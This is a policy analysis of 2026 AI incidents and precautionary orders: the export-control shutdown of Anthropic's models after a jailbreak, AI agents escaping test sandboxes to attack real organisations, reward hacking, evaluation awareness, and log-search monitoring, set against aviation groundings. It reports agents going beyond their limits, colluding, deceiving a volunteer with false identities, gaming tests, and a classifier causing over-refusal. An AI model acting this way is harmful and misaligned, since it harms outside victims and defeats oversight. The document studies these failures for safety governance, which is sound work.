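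Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the Commerce Department's letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department privately notify a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has regularly sent such letters about semiconductor exports to China, usually naming particular customers. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the military intelligence rule to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide.

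Lawyers also doubted that using a model remotely is an export, because the user receives only answers while the model stays on the company's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as outside export control, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring it under that control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply, that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its answers. The essay finds this argument weak, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favourable to the government. He thought the legal framework was plausible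 on its face, but that a ban on all foreign access would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. Legion could not easily use the argument that had defeated the first drilling halt in 2010, because the export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A court could still review whether Lutnick had the power to issue the order, but could less readily review how well he had explained it. He withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, before any court had decided whether it was lawful.

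### Two accounts of the weakness

The government's case began with Anthropic's repeated warnings that the hacking abilities of its Mythos models were too dangerous for general release. If so, Fable 5 was safe only as long as its safeguards held. Within three days, a partner that both sides trusted reported bypassing them. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the issue.

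Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed this kind of assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through review by other departments and said none was required.

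Anthropic replied that the finding was minor and that other public models could do the same things. In its June tests, several less capable models found the same flaws. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was far out of proportion. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

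On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the finding. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but other researchers with Amazon's report could repeat them, and the government has published nothing that contradicts the results. Anthropic also says CAISI tested both the original and the later safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

Officials could still worry that a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one specific behaviour, was a sign of a more serious flaw. The strength of that evidence depends on how often testers find narrow jailbreaks in sound safeguards. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find them, and it believes that every developer's models have them. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Fable 5's safeguards were badly flawed, and that testers would find a narrow jailbreak in every flawed system and in 95% of sound ones. Finding one would then raise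 the chance of a serious flaw only to about 10.5%. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, would have been much stronger evidence, but Anthropic said that testers had not found one in thousands of hours of testing.

### Too wide and too narrow

If Anthropic was right about the other models, the order was too narrow to remove the danger, because anyone could get the same help from GPT-5.5 or from Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that stayed online. The order was also too broad, because it withdrew all of Fable 5's other uses to block help that was available elsewhere. Extending it to every model with the same weakness would have been more consistent but shut down much of the industry over a minor finding.

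An administration official told Axios that the order covered only these two models because no other model had reached the level of Mythos. On this view, the danger lay in the powerful model underlying both and the abilities a better jailbreak might unlock. That justifies treating Fable 5 differently from GPT-5.5, but it does not explain the restriction on Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had most of those abilities without a jailbreak.

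The earlier dispute over the South Korean firm better explains why the order included Mythos 5. It also fits the letter's legal ground, the risk that a model would reach a foreign military. If the dispute was the reason, the government combined two problems in one order. Fable 5 might need stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 might need better vetting of its customers.

Restricting access by nationality was a poor way to address either problem. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while British government researchers testing it for weaknesses could not. Restricting cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 would have matched the reported danger better and left its other uses alone. Anthropic could probably have tightened its existing classifiers within days, although that might not have caught this particular jailbreak.

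### How access returned

The government first restored Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the danger depends on who is using the model, since officials could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

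He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own count, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

Anthropic had also promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's withdrawal letter as reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In its own statement, Anthropic said it would give government testers early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also said it would report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide staff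 and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

Only the classifier addressed the weakness that Amazon had found. The promises about future models resemble the conditions added during the 737 MAX grounding, but the FAA published its conditions and tied each one to a fault. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. He also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria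 for reimposing them and promises no notice, hearing or appeal.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can already do
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
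- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone can obtain the technique

ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* reports that the resulting scale has five levels, from informational to critical. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion and probably on the second. With a shared scale, officials and the company could at least have seen which of these judgements they disagreed about.

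The first criterion compares a jailbreak with tools already available, including other AI models, so the same ability will score lower each time another company releases it. This is reasonable when deciding about one model, because withdrawing that model would achieve little. But if every developer reasons this way, a dangerous ability can spread through the industry without any single jailbreak scoring high enough to prompt action.

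Anthropic proposes to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. A precautionary order has to come earlier, while people still disagree about how severe the problem is. Anthropic's draft would be more useful for precautionary orders if it also specified what a developer should do with an unconfirmed report, and for how long.

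### The cost to customers and defenders

Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8, so few lost AI assistance altogether, but some had built products around the newer model. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company's complaint called the harm "existential", a plaintiff's claim that is hard to check. Lawyers at Spencer Fane identify a more ordinary problem. Many contracts cover short outages and permanent withdrawals but not an 18-day government suspension.

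The loss to defenders matters more for judging the order, because it reduced security. Glasswing members had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems, and attackers with other tools could keep working while those members waited. Approved American organisations regained access to Mythos after two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models, also lost access. A full accounting would weigh this lost protection against any attacks the order prevented, which would be very few if other models really did offer attackers the same help.

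Some problems continued after the order ended. Users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions and more coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order undermined the government's own programme for selling American AI abroad.

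### The limits on GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the government had requested the limit and approved each company. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the limits as the quickest route to a wider release, which followed on 9 July.

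Officials made the request so they could test the model's security before its public release, not in response to a reported failure. No existing customers lost a service they relied on, so the 13-day delay was much less disruptive than withdrawing a model already in use. The request also weakened the suspicion that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted earlier in the year over limits on military use of its models.

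OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had just seen what happened when Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

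## AI developers' own reviews after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, while it was still investigating. Other developers ran similar tests on similar models, so they had to decide what to do about them before anyone could fully explain what had happened at OpenAI. The Commerce Department had made that kind of decision for Anthropic in June, but this time developers made it themselves.

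### Anthropic's search

Anthropic began reviewing the records of its cyber evaluations on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. These evaluations test how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Developers usually run them with some safeguards switched off to see what the model can do. The main protection left is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep the model away from real systems.

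Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. On the first day, staff found transcripts suggesting that Claude had got online, and the company stopped all its cyber evaluations without waiting to confirm that Claude had harmed anyone. By the next day, it had identified three incidents, which involved six runs and affected three organisations.

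In each case Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that ran the test environment. Claude attacked real organisations, and in the worst case it reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

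Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, and the earliest incident dated from April. Gizmodo suggested that the hacks might never have become known without OpenAI's disclosure.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000, which is too rare for spot checks to find reliably. Before this review, Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs, and a 10% sample would have missed them all about half the time. The rate also varied widely between tests, as four of the six runs came from one exercise whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real website.

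### Searching by outcome

OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic searched for any internet access from tests that should have had none, and found three incidents with a different cause. A search for only that flaw would have missed all three, because Anthropic's models did not need a flaw to get online.

In the first days after a failure, people usually know the outcome best. The FAA used similar reasoning in its 2025 MD-11 order, which covered every similar engine pylon before the agency had determined what broke. AI developers have an advantage over airlines because they can search saved transcripts for past failures, while an airline has to open up each aircraft.

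ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against treating the summer's incidents as one repeated failure, since different controls failed in each. The warning is right about repairs, because patching a software flaw does not close a connection someone left open. But the possibility of different causes makes it even more important that investigators do not assume a cause in advance.

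Anthropic still defined the outcome rather narrowly. It searched for internet access that nobody had intended, which left out tests where the evaluator allowed access on purpose. In one such test that same week, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), models took harmful actions against real people. A search for any action against someone outside the test would have covered both kinds of case.

The first search also missed a set of runs with internet access, which staff found in August while assembling transcripts for an outside investigator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these runs contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company had relied on AI agents for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly.

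It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Finding the four known incidents again is only modest evidence that the wider search was thorough. A search that detects 80% of incidents would find all four about 41% of the time, and one that detects only half would find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

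### Pauses and conditions for restarting

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, reports that the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models while it investigated and, for a shorter time, paused its own. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Before restarting, it added a classifier that detects attempts to escape or unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk internal tests to stronger sandboxes.

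Anthropic extended the pause to part of its training, although none of the reported incidents had happened there. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Each task runs in an environment that supplies the tools and the scoring. Anthropic paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks. In these environments, as in the failed tests, a model worked on its own with tools it might misuse.

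Most of this training had resumed by 31 August. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed an updated classifier. Because Anthropic set conditions for separate groups of environments, training on the sound ones could resume before the most doubtful were cleared.

Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards also had to meet new conditions before their cyber evaluations resumed:

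- a sandbox with no internet access by default, which they verify before each evaluation
- a closely supervised trial in which the model tries to escape
- confirmation that the exercise has a solution, because models look for other routes when it doesn't
- a prompt that forbids going online, instead of one that merely states there is no connection
- live monitoring that ends any run in which the model goes out of bounds

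Anthropic had carried out a broader inspection that spring, before it knew of any of these incidents. Staff were creating training environments faster than they could check them, and some rewarded cheating. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to earn rewards without doing the task properly. In February the company had discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of this, and resumed from an earlier saved version.

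In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, and reinstated each one only after staff had fixed it. Finding that many problems makes a month of inspection easy to justify. However, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

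### From operational failure to alignment failure

In July Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. On this account, Claude attacked real systems because the prompt had led it to treat them as part of the exercise.

The July report already contained evidence against that account. In all four runs of the worst incident, Opus 4.7 eventually noted in its written reasoning that the target was real, but it did not stop the attack for that reason. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Only the newest of the three models stopped once it had evidence that its target was real.

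By 31 August the company was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment failures. The alignment failures were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to keep a convenient belief, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes the company's admission in September that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". The earlier claims had rested on the models' written reasoning. For the later assessment, researchers also reran parts of the transcripts and examined the models' internal activity.

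The change affects how broad any order should be. If the only fault was an open connection, Anthropic needed to check only Irregular's environments and others with the same fault. But a reckless model can cause harm in any environment that gives it the means. The AISI tests are evidence that the model was reckless, because the internet access there was intentional and Mythos 5 still acted against real people.

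Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments are partly to blame. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The experiment shows that enough training of this kind can produce such behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the actual incidents, because the production models had trained on a different mix. Anthropic did not need to answer that question before pausing its tests in July.

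### One supplier and several developers

Irregular ran tests for other developers too. On 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted it about the incidents, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI models had also reached the internet and exploited a real website. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. It said that Irregular had paused the evaluations and that OpenAI would review its own approach to outside testing.

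Meta followed within days. An Irregular spokesperson attributes Meta's incident to the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed (Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

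| Organisation | How it learned of the incident | When it went public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search, from 23 July | 30 July, with a fourth incident on 9 September |
| AISI | A security alert on 28 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI (outside tests) | Irregular on 29 July, AISI on 3 August | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular, in late July | By 6 August |
| Google | Irregular, in late July | 18 September |

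Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a series of apparently separate breakouts was largely one problem at one supplier. A single fault had put all of the models online, so the four announcements were not independent evidence about the models. An aviation regulator that finds a bad part can send one directive to everyone who uses it. In this case the supplier, Irregular, had to notify its clients, and each client then decided what to tell the public.

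Google confirmed its incidents only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said it had not disclosed them earlier because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped once it recognised the mistake, according to Origo's *Elszabadult a Google mesterséges intelligenciája, három valódi céget is feltört* (2026). RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów* reports that Google had investigated the incidents and informed the affected companies and federal authorities before confirming them. Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, criticised Google for disclosing late and for ruling out a more serious danger too quickly.

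AISI discovered its incident on 28 July, when an alarm during a live test alerted security staff to unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent created false identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

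Ten runs in 122 is 8%, about 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first review. The two figures measure different things, because AISI had given every agent internet access and a hard task. But the gap shows that an average over many thousands of runs reveals little about the riskiest tests. AISI has since begun auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

Another case involved Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. ComplexDiscovery reports that the testing firm Frontier Security caught the model copying a test's answers from a public website that its sandbox did not block. The copying made the test result worthless, but Kimi had not broken into anyone's systems.

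### OpenAI's earlier warnings

OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, agent activity caused an outage. The security team fixed a weakness it knew about and rebuilt the affected service. The tests then resumed, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

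The Decoder describes these as warning signs that OpenAI "apparently ignored". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of the signals should have led to an earlier response, and says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. Boeing and the FAA had a similar problem with the MD-11, as each knew of only some of the earlier bearing failures.

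Resuming the tests in July was probably the worst of these decisions. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, much as Samsung in 2016 had replaced the batteries it blamed. But agents had already got online during tests that should have had no internet access, and nobody had established how often this had happened. Searching the transcripts for such cases, as Anthropic began doing about two weeks later, might have shown that the fixes were not enough. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It made that estimate in hindsight, and the monitors were not running on those tests.

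After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the new safeguards. For the most severe alerts, the company now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, staff had needed a reason to stop. Pausing by default is sensible for tests, since it wastes some time and computing power but doesn't interrupt a service to customers.

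### METR's investigation

OpenAI also let in outside investigators. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

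OpenAI limited METR's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The review also did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs, so METR could not judge whether those repairs would work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report noted it.

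METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and it said these agents were often unreliable. It also acknowledged that publishing a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this concern had influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings. The NTSB has less reason to worry about this because it can investigate a crash without an airline's invitation.

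METR thinks a full investigation should also trace the behaviour to particular training runs, if possible, and assess whether the developer's remedies would address the root causes. The Decoder reports that METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower inquiries to establish basic facts sooner. METR's later agreement with Anthropic is broader than its agreement with OpenAI. It runs for an initial eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

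### The limits of voluntary review

Anthropic's review was quick and useful, but it depended on the company choosing to search for incidents and publish what it found. Developers have no common method for such a search. Comparing Anthropic's four incidents with Google's three requires knowing how many tests each company searched, and how well.

Each developer also chooses the scope of its own review. A company could set the scope to avoid bad news, but it can also miss things by mistake, as Anthropic did with the January incident. That incident came to light because staff were preparing records for METR, so the outside investigation was useful before it began.

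Developers also have no general duty to publish what they find. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki only after Reuters reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. Anthropic published more than most, but the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he requested or told him how often its internally used models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year.

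When a developer announces nothing, the public cannot tell whether it found break-ins, searched and found none, or never searched. In August, Google knew of three break-ins and had announced none. The FAA avoided this problem with the Mallard seaplane in 2005 by requiring owners to report their inspection results even if they found no damage.

AI developers could do something similar by publishing how many runs they searched, how they chose them, and how well the search worked. They could test the search by planting realistic examples of incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it detects. If they planted 29 examples and the search found them all, they could be 95% confident that it catches at least nine in ten incidents of that kind.

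## Which conditions carry over to deployed AI systems

The table lists the main orders by date. In most of these cases, somebody had to act before anyone could fully explain the failure.

| Case | Shared feature | Action | Exit criterion | Duration | Cause found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | Aircraft model | Grounding | No fatal design flaw found | About five weeks | Yes, maintenance damage |
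| Mallard, 2005 | Aircraft model | Inspection before flight | Inspection done and damage repaired | Varied by aircraft | Not when ordered |
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Blowout preventers and spill-response ships | Halt | Fixed end date, lifted early after new rules | About four months, with a gap | Yes, after the halt |
| Boeing 787, 2013 | Battery model | Grounding | Modified battery system | Three months | No |
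| Galaxy Note 7, 2016 | One supplier's battery, then the whole phone | Recall | A different battery, then none | Permanent | Yes, after the recalls |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Flight-control software | Grounding | New software, rerouted wiring and training | 20 months | Yes, mostly before the order |
| PW4000 engine, 2021 | Fan-blade design | Inspection before flight | Blades pass a scan | Varied by engine | Fatigue, suspected at once |
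| J&J vaccine, 2021 | The vaccine | Recommended pause | Review of the cases | Ten days | Yes, nearly five years later |
| Cruise, 2023 | Driving software | Permit suspension and company halt | Regulator's approval | Driverless service never resumed | Yes |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Model version | Rollback | Earlier version restored | About a day | Partly |
| MD-11, 2025 | Engine-pylon design | Inspection order that grounded the fleet | New bearing and repeated inspections | Six months | Mechanism yes, root cause not yet |
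| A320, 2025 | Software version | Rollback before next flight | Earlier version installed | Days for most aircraft | Not with certainty |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Two named models | Licence rule that led to a shutdown | None stated | 18 days for Fable 5 | Weakness known, seriousness disputed |
| Anthropic's cyber tests, 2026 | Possible internet access | Pause and log search | New monitoring and sandboxes | Weeks | Open connection yes, model behaviour partly |

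Orders rarely went wrong because the cause was unknown. The 787 returned to service without a known cause, and Samsung's first recall failed even though the company's theory of the cause was partly right. The first drilling halt was issued without explaining the link between the rigs, the MD-11 order included no inspection, and the Fable 5 order set no condition for lifting it.

An order issued before the cause is known therefore needs:

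- a feature that really links the failed system to the others
- an inspection that can find the defect
- a way to stop that does less harm than the defect might
- the ability to reach every system it covers
- an exit criterion that does not depend on the root cause
- records that survive long enough for someone to study them

Aviation usually meets the conditions about reach and records easily. The FAA keeps a register of aircraft, and investigators can examine the fracture surface of a broken part. For AI, both conditions depend on the developer's choices about how to release the model and what to store.

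### What an AI failure has in common with other systems

Every copy of an AI model runs on the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. A defect in the weights is therefore in every copy, as MCAS was in every 737 MAX. A defective model may still work normally until it receives a particular kind of input, just as MCAS became dangerous only after a false sensor reading. Officials can then be sure which systems have the defect without knowing what triggers it.

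But the fault may not be in the weights. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan separate the causes built into a system from those that arise where someone uses it. The built-in causes include training data, training methods, the system prompt and scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its users and tools. The local causes include an unclear task, a tool with too many permissions and hostile text on a web page. Each suspected fault points to a different scope:

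| Suspected fault | Systems the order should cover |
|---|---|
| Weights of one model | All copies, including those that customers have trained further |
| Training data or method | Other models trained the same way |
| Base model | Every model built on it, whoever sells it |
| System prompt | Products that use the prompt |
| Serving software or hardware | Requests that pass through it, whatever the model |
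| Scaffolding or a tool | Agents that use it, whatever the model |
| Hostile text | Agents that may read such text and can act on it |

In May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok then brought up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An order against the underlying model would have covered any other product built on it, including those that never used that prompt.

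The right scope is harder to choose when outsiders cannot see inside the system. Researchers found in 2025 that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away confidential data without its user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories why Copilot had complied. Its filters had missed the email, but the model might also have mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. If better filters were enough, only Copilot needed repair, but if the model was at fault, other products built on it might have had the same weakness.

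### Inspecting a model that may recognise the test

Engineers who inspect parts for cracks measure how often they miss one. For metal parts whose fracture could endanger astronauts, NASA requires an inspection that finds at least 90% of flaws of a given size, with 95% confidence. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (2021), by Koshti, Parker and colleagues, describes one accepted method, which uses at least 29 specimens with known flaws. An inspector who finds all 29 meets the standard. The same arithmetic applies to a log search that finds all 29 planted incidents. NASA also uses specimens without flaws, because otherwise an inspector who called every part cracked would pass.

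When a part passes inspection, NASA's engineers assume it still contains the largest flaw that most inspectors might miss, in the worst possible place. They then calculate how long the part would last with that flaw (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022, *Guidebook for the Design and Analysis of a NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation*).

AI researchers have begun to make their own test cases. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a particular country, that it would not admit to when asked. An AI agent then tried to uncover the behaviours with various tools. Its success depended heavily on the training method. It caught models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents more easily than those that had learned it from demonstrations.

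A detection rate measured on implanted defects may not hold for defects that arose by accident. NASA faces a similar problem with artificial cracks, but its engineers can compare signals from these cracks with signals from natural flaws. That comparison is harder for AI because researchers understand few natural defects well enough to use them.

Unlike a crack, a model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11%. Anyone who relied on unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model noticed tests less often.

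Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. In some experiments, adding or removing the model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. Other experiments, on models with public weights, found small effects at most. An official who has to rely on a test the next day cannot assume that the effect is small.

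Interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal activity, might reveal whether it recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a classifier can detect differences between two sets of prompts even if the model never recognised any of them as a test.

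Donnelly and colleagues tried to measure directly whether a model recognises a test. They trained a model to add a § sign to its answer whenever it recognised one, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. None of the three families of interpretability methods they tried could reliably predict from the model's earlier activity whether the sign would appear. The trained model is artificial, and real ones may be easier to interpret in some respects, but the researchers thought their setting was fairly easy because the model relied on obvious cues.

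Searching logs avoids much of this problem because they record what a model did in real use. But a search can find only failures that have already happened and left a trace. Automated monitors also miss a good deal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents. During a precautionary order, developers should therefore ask users for reports as well as search their own records.

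### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time it runs, and testers see no failure in n independent runs. The chance of that clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with it, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

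After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000. That would be reassuring for a tool people use twice a week, but an agent that runs a million times a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. Showing that it fails less than once in a million runs would take about three million runs without a failure.

The bound also holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand near-copies of one prompt provide much less evidence than 3,000 different tasks. Suppose an agent is dangerous only when its password has expired, and the password has expired in 1% of the tests. Only about 30 of the 3,000 runs cover the dangerous situation, so the failure rate there could be as high as 10%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers apply the same rule to groups of patients. The bound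 is similarly weak for a small group.

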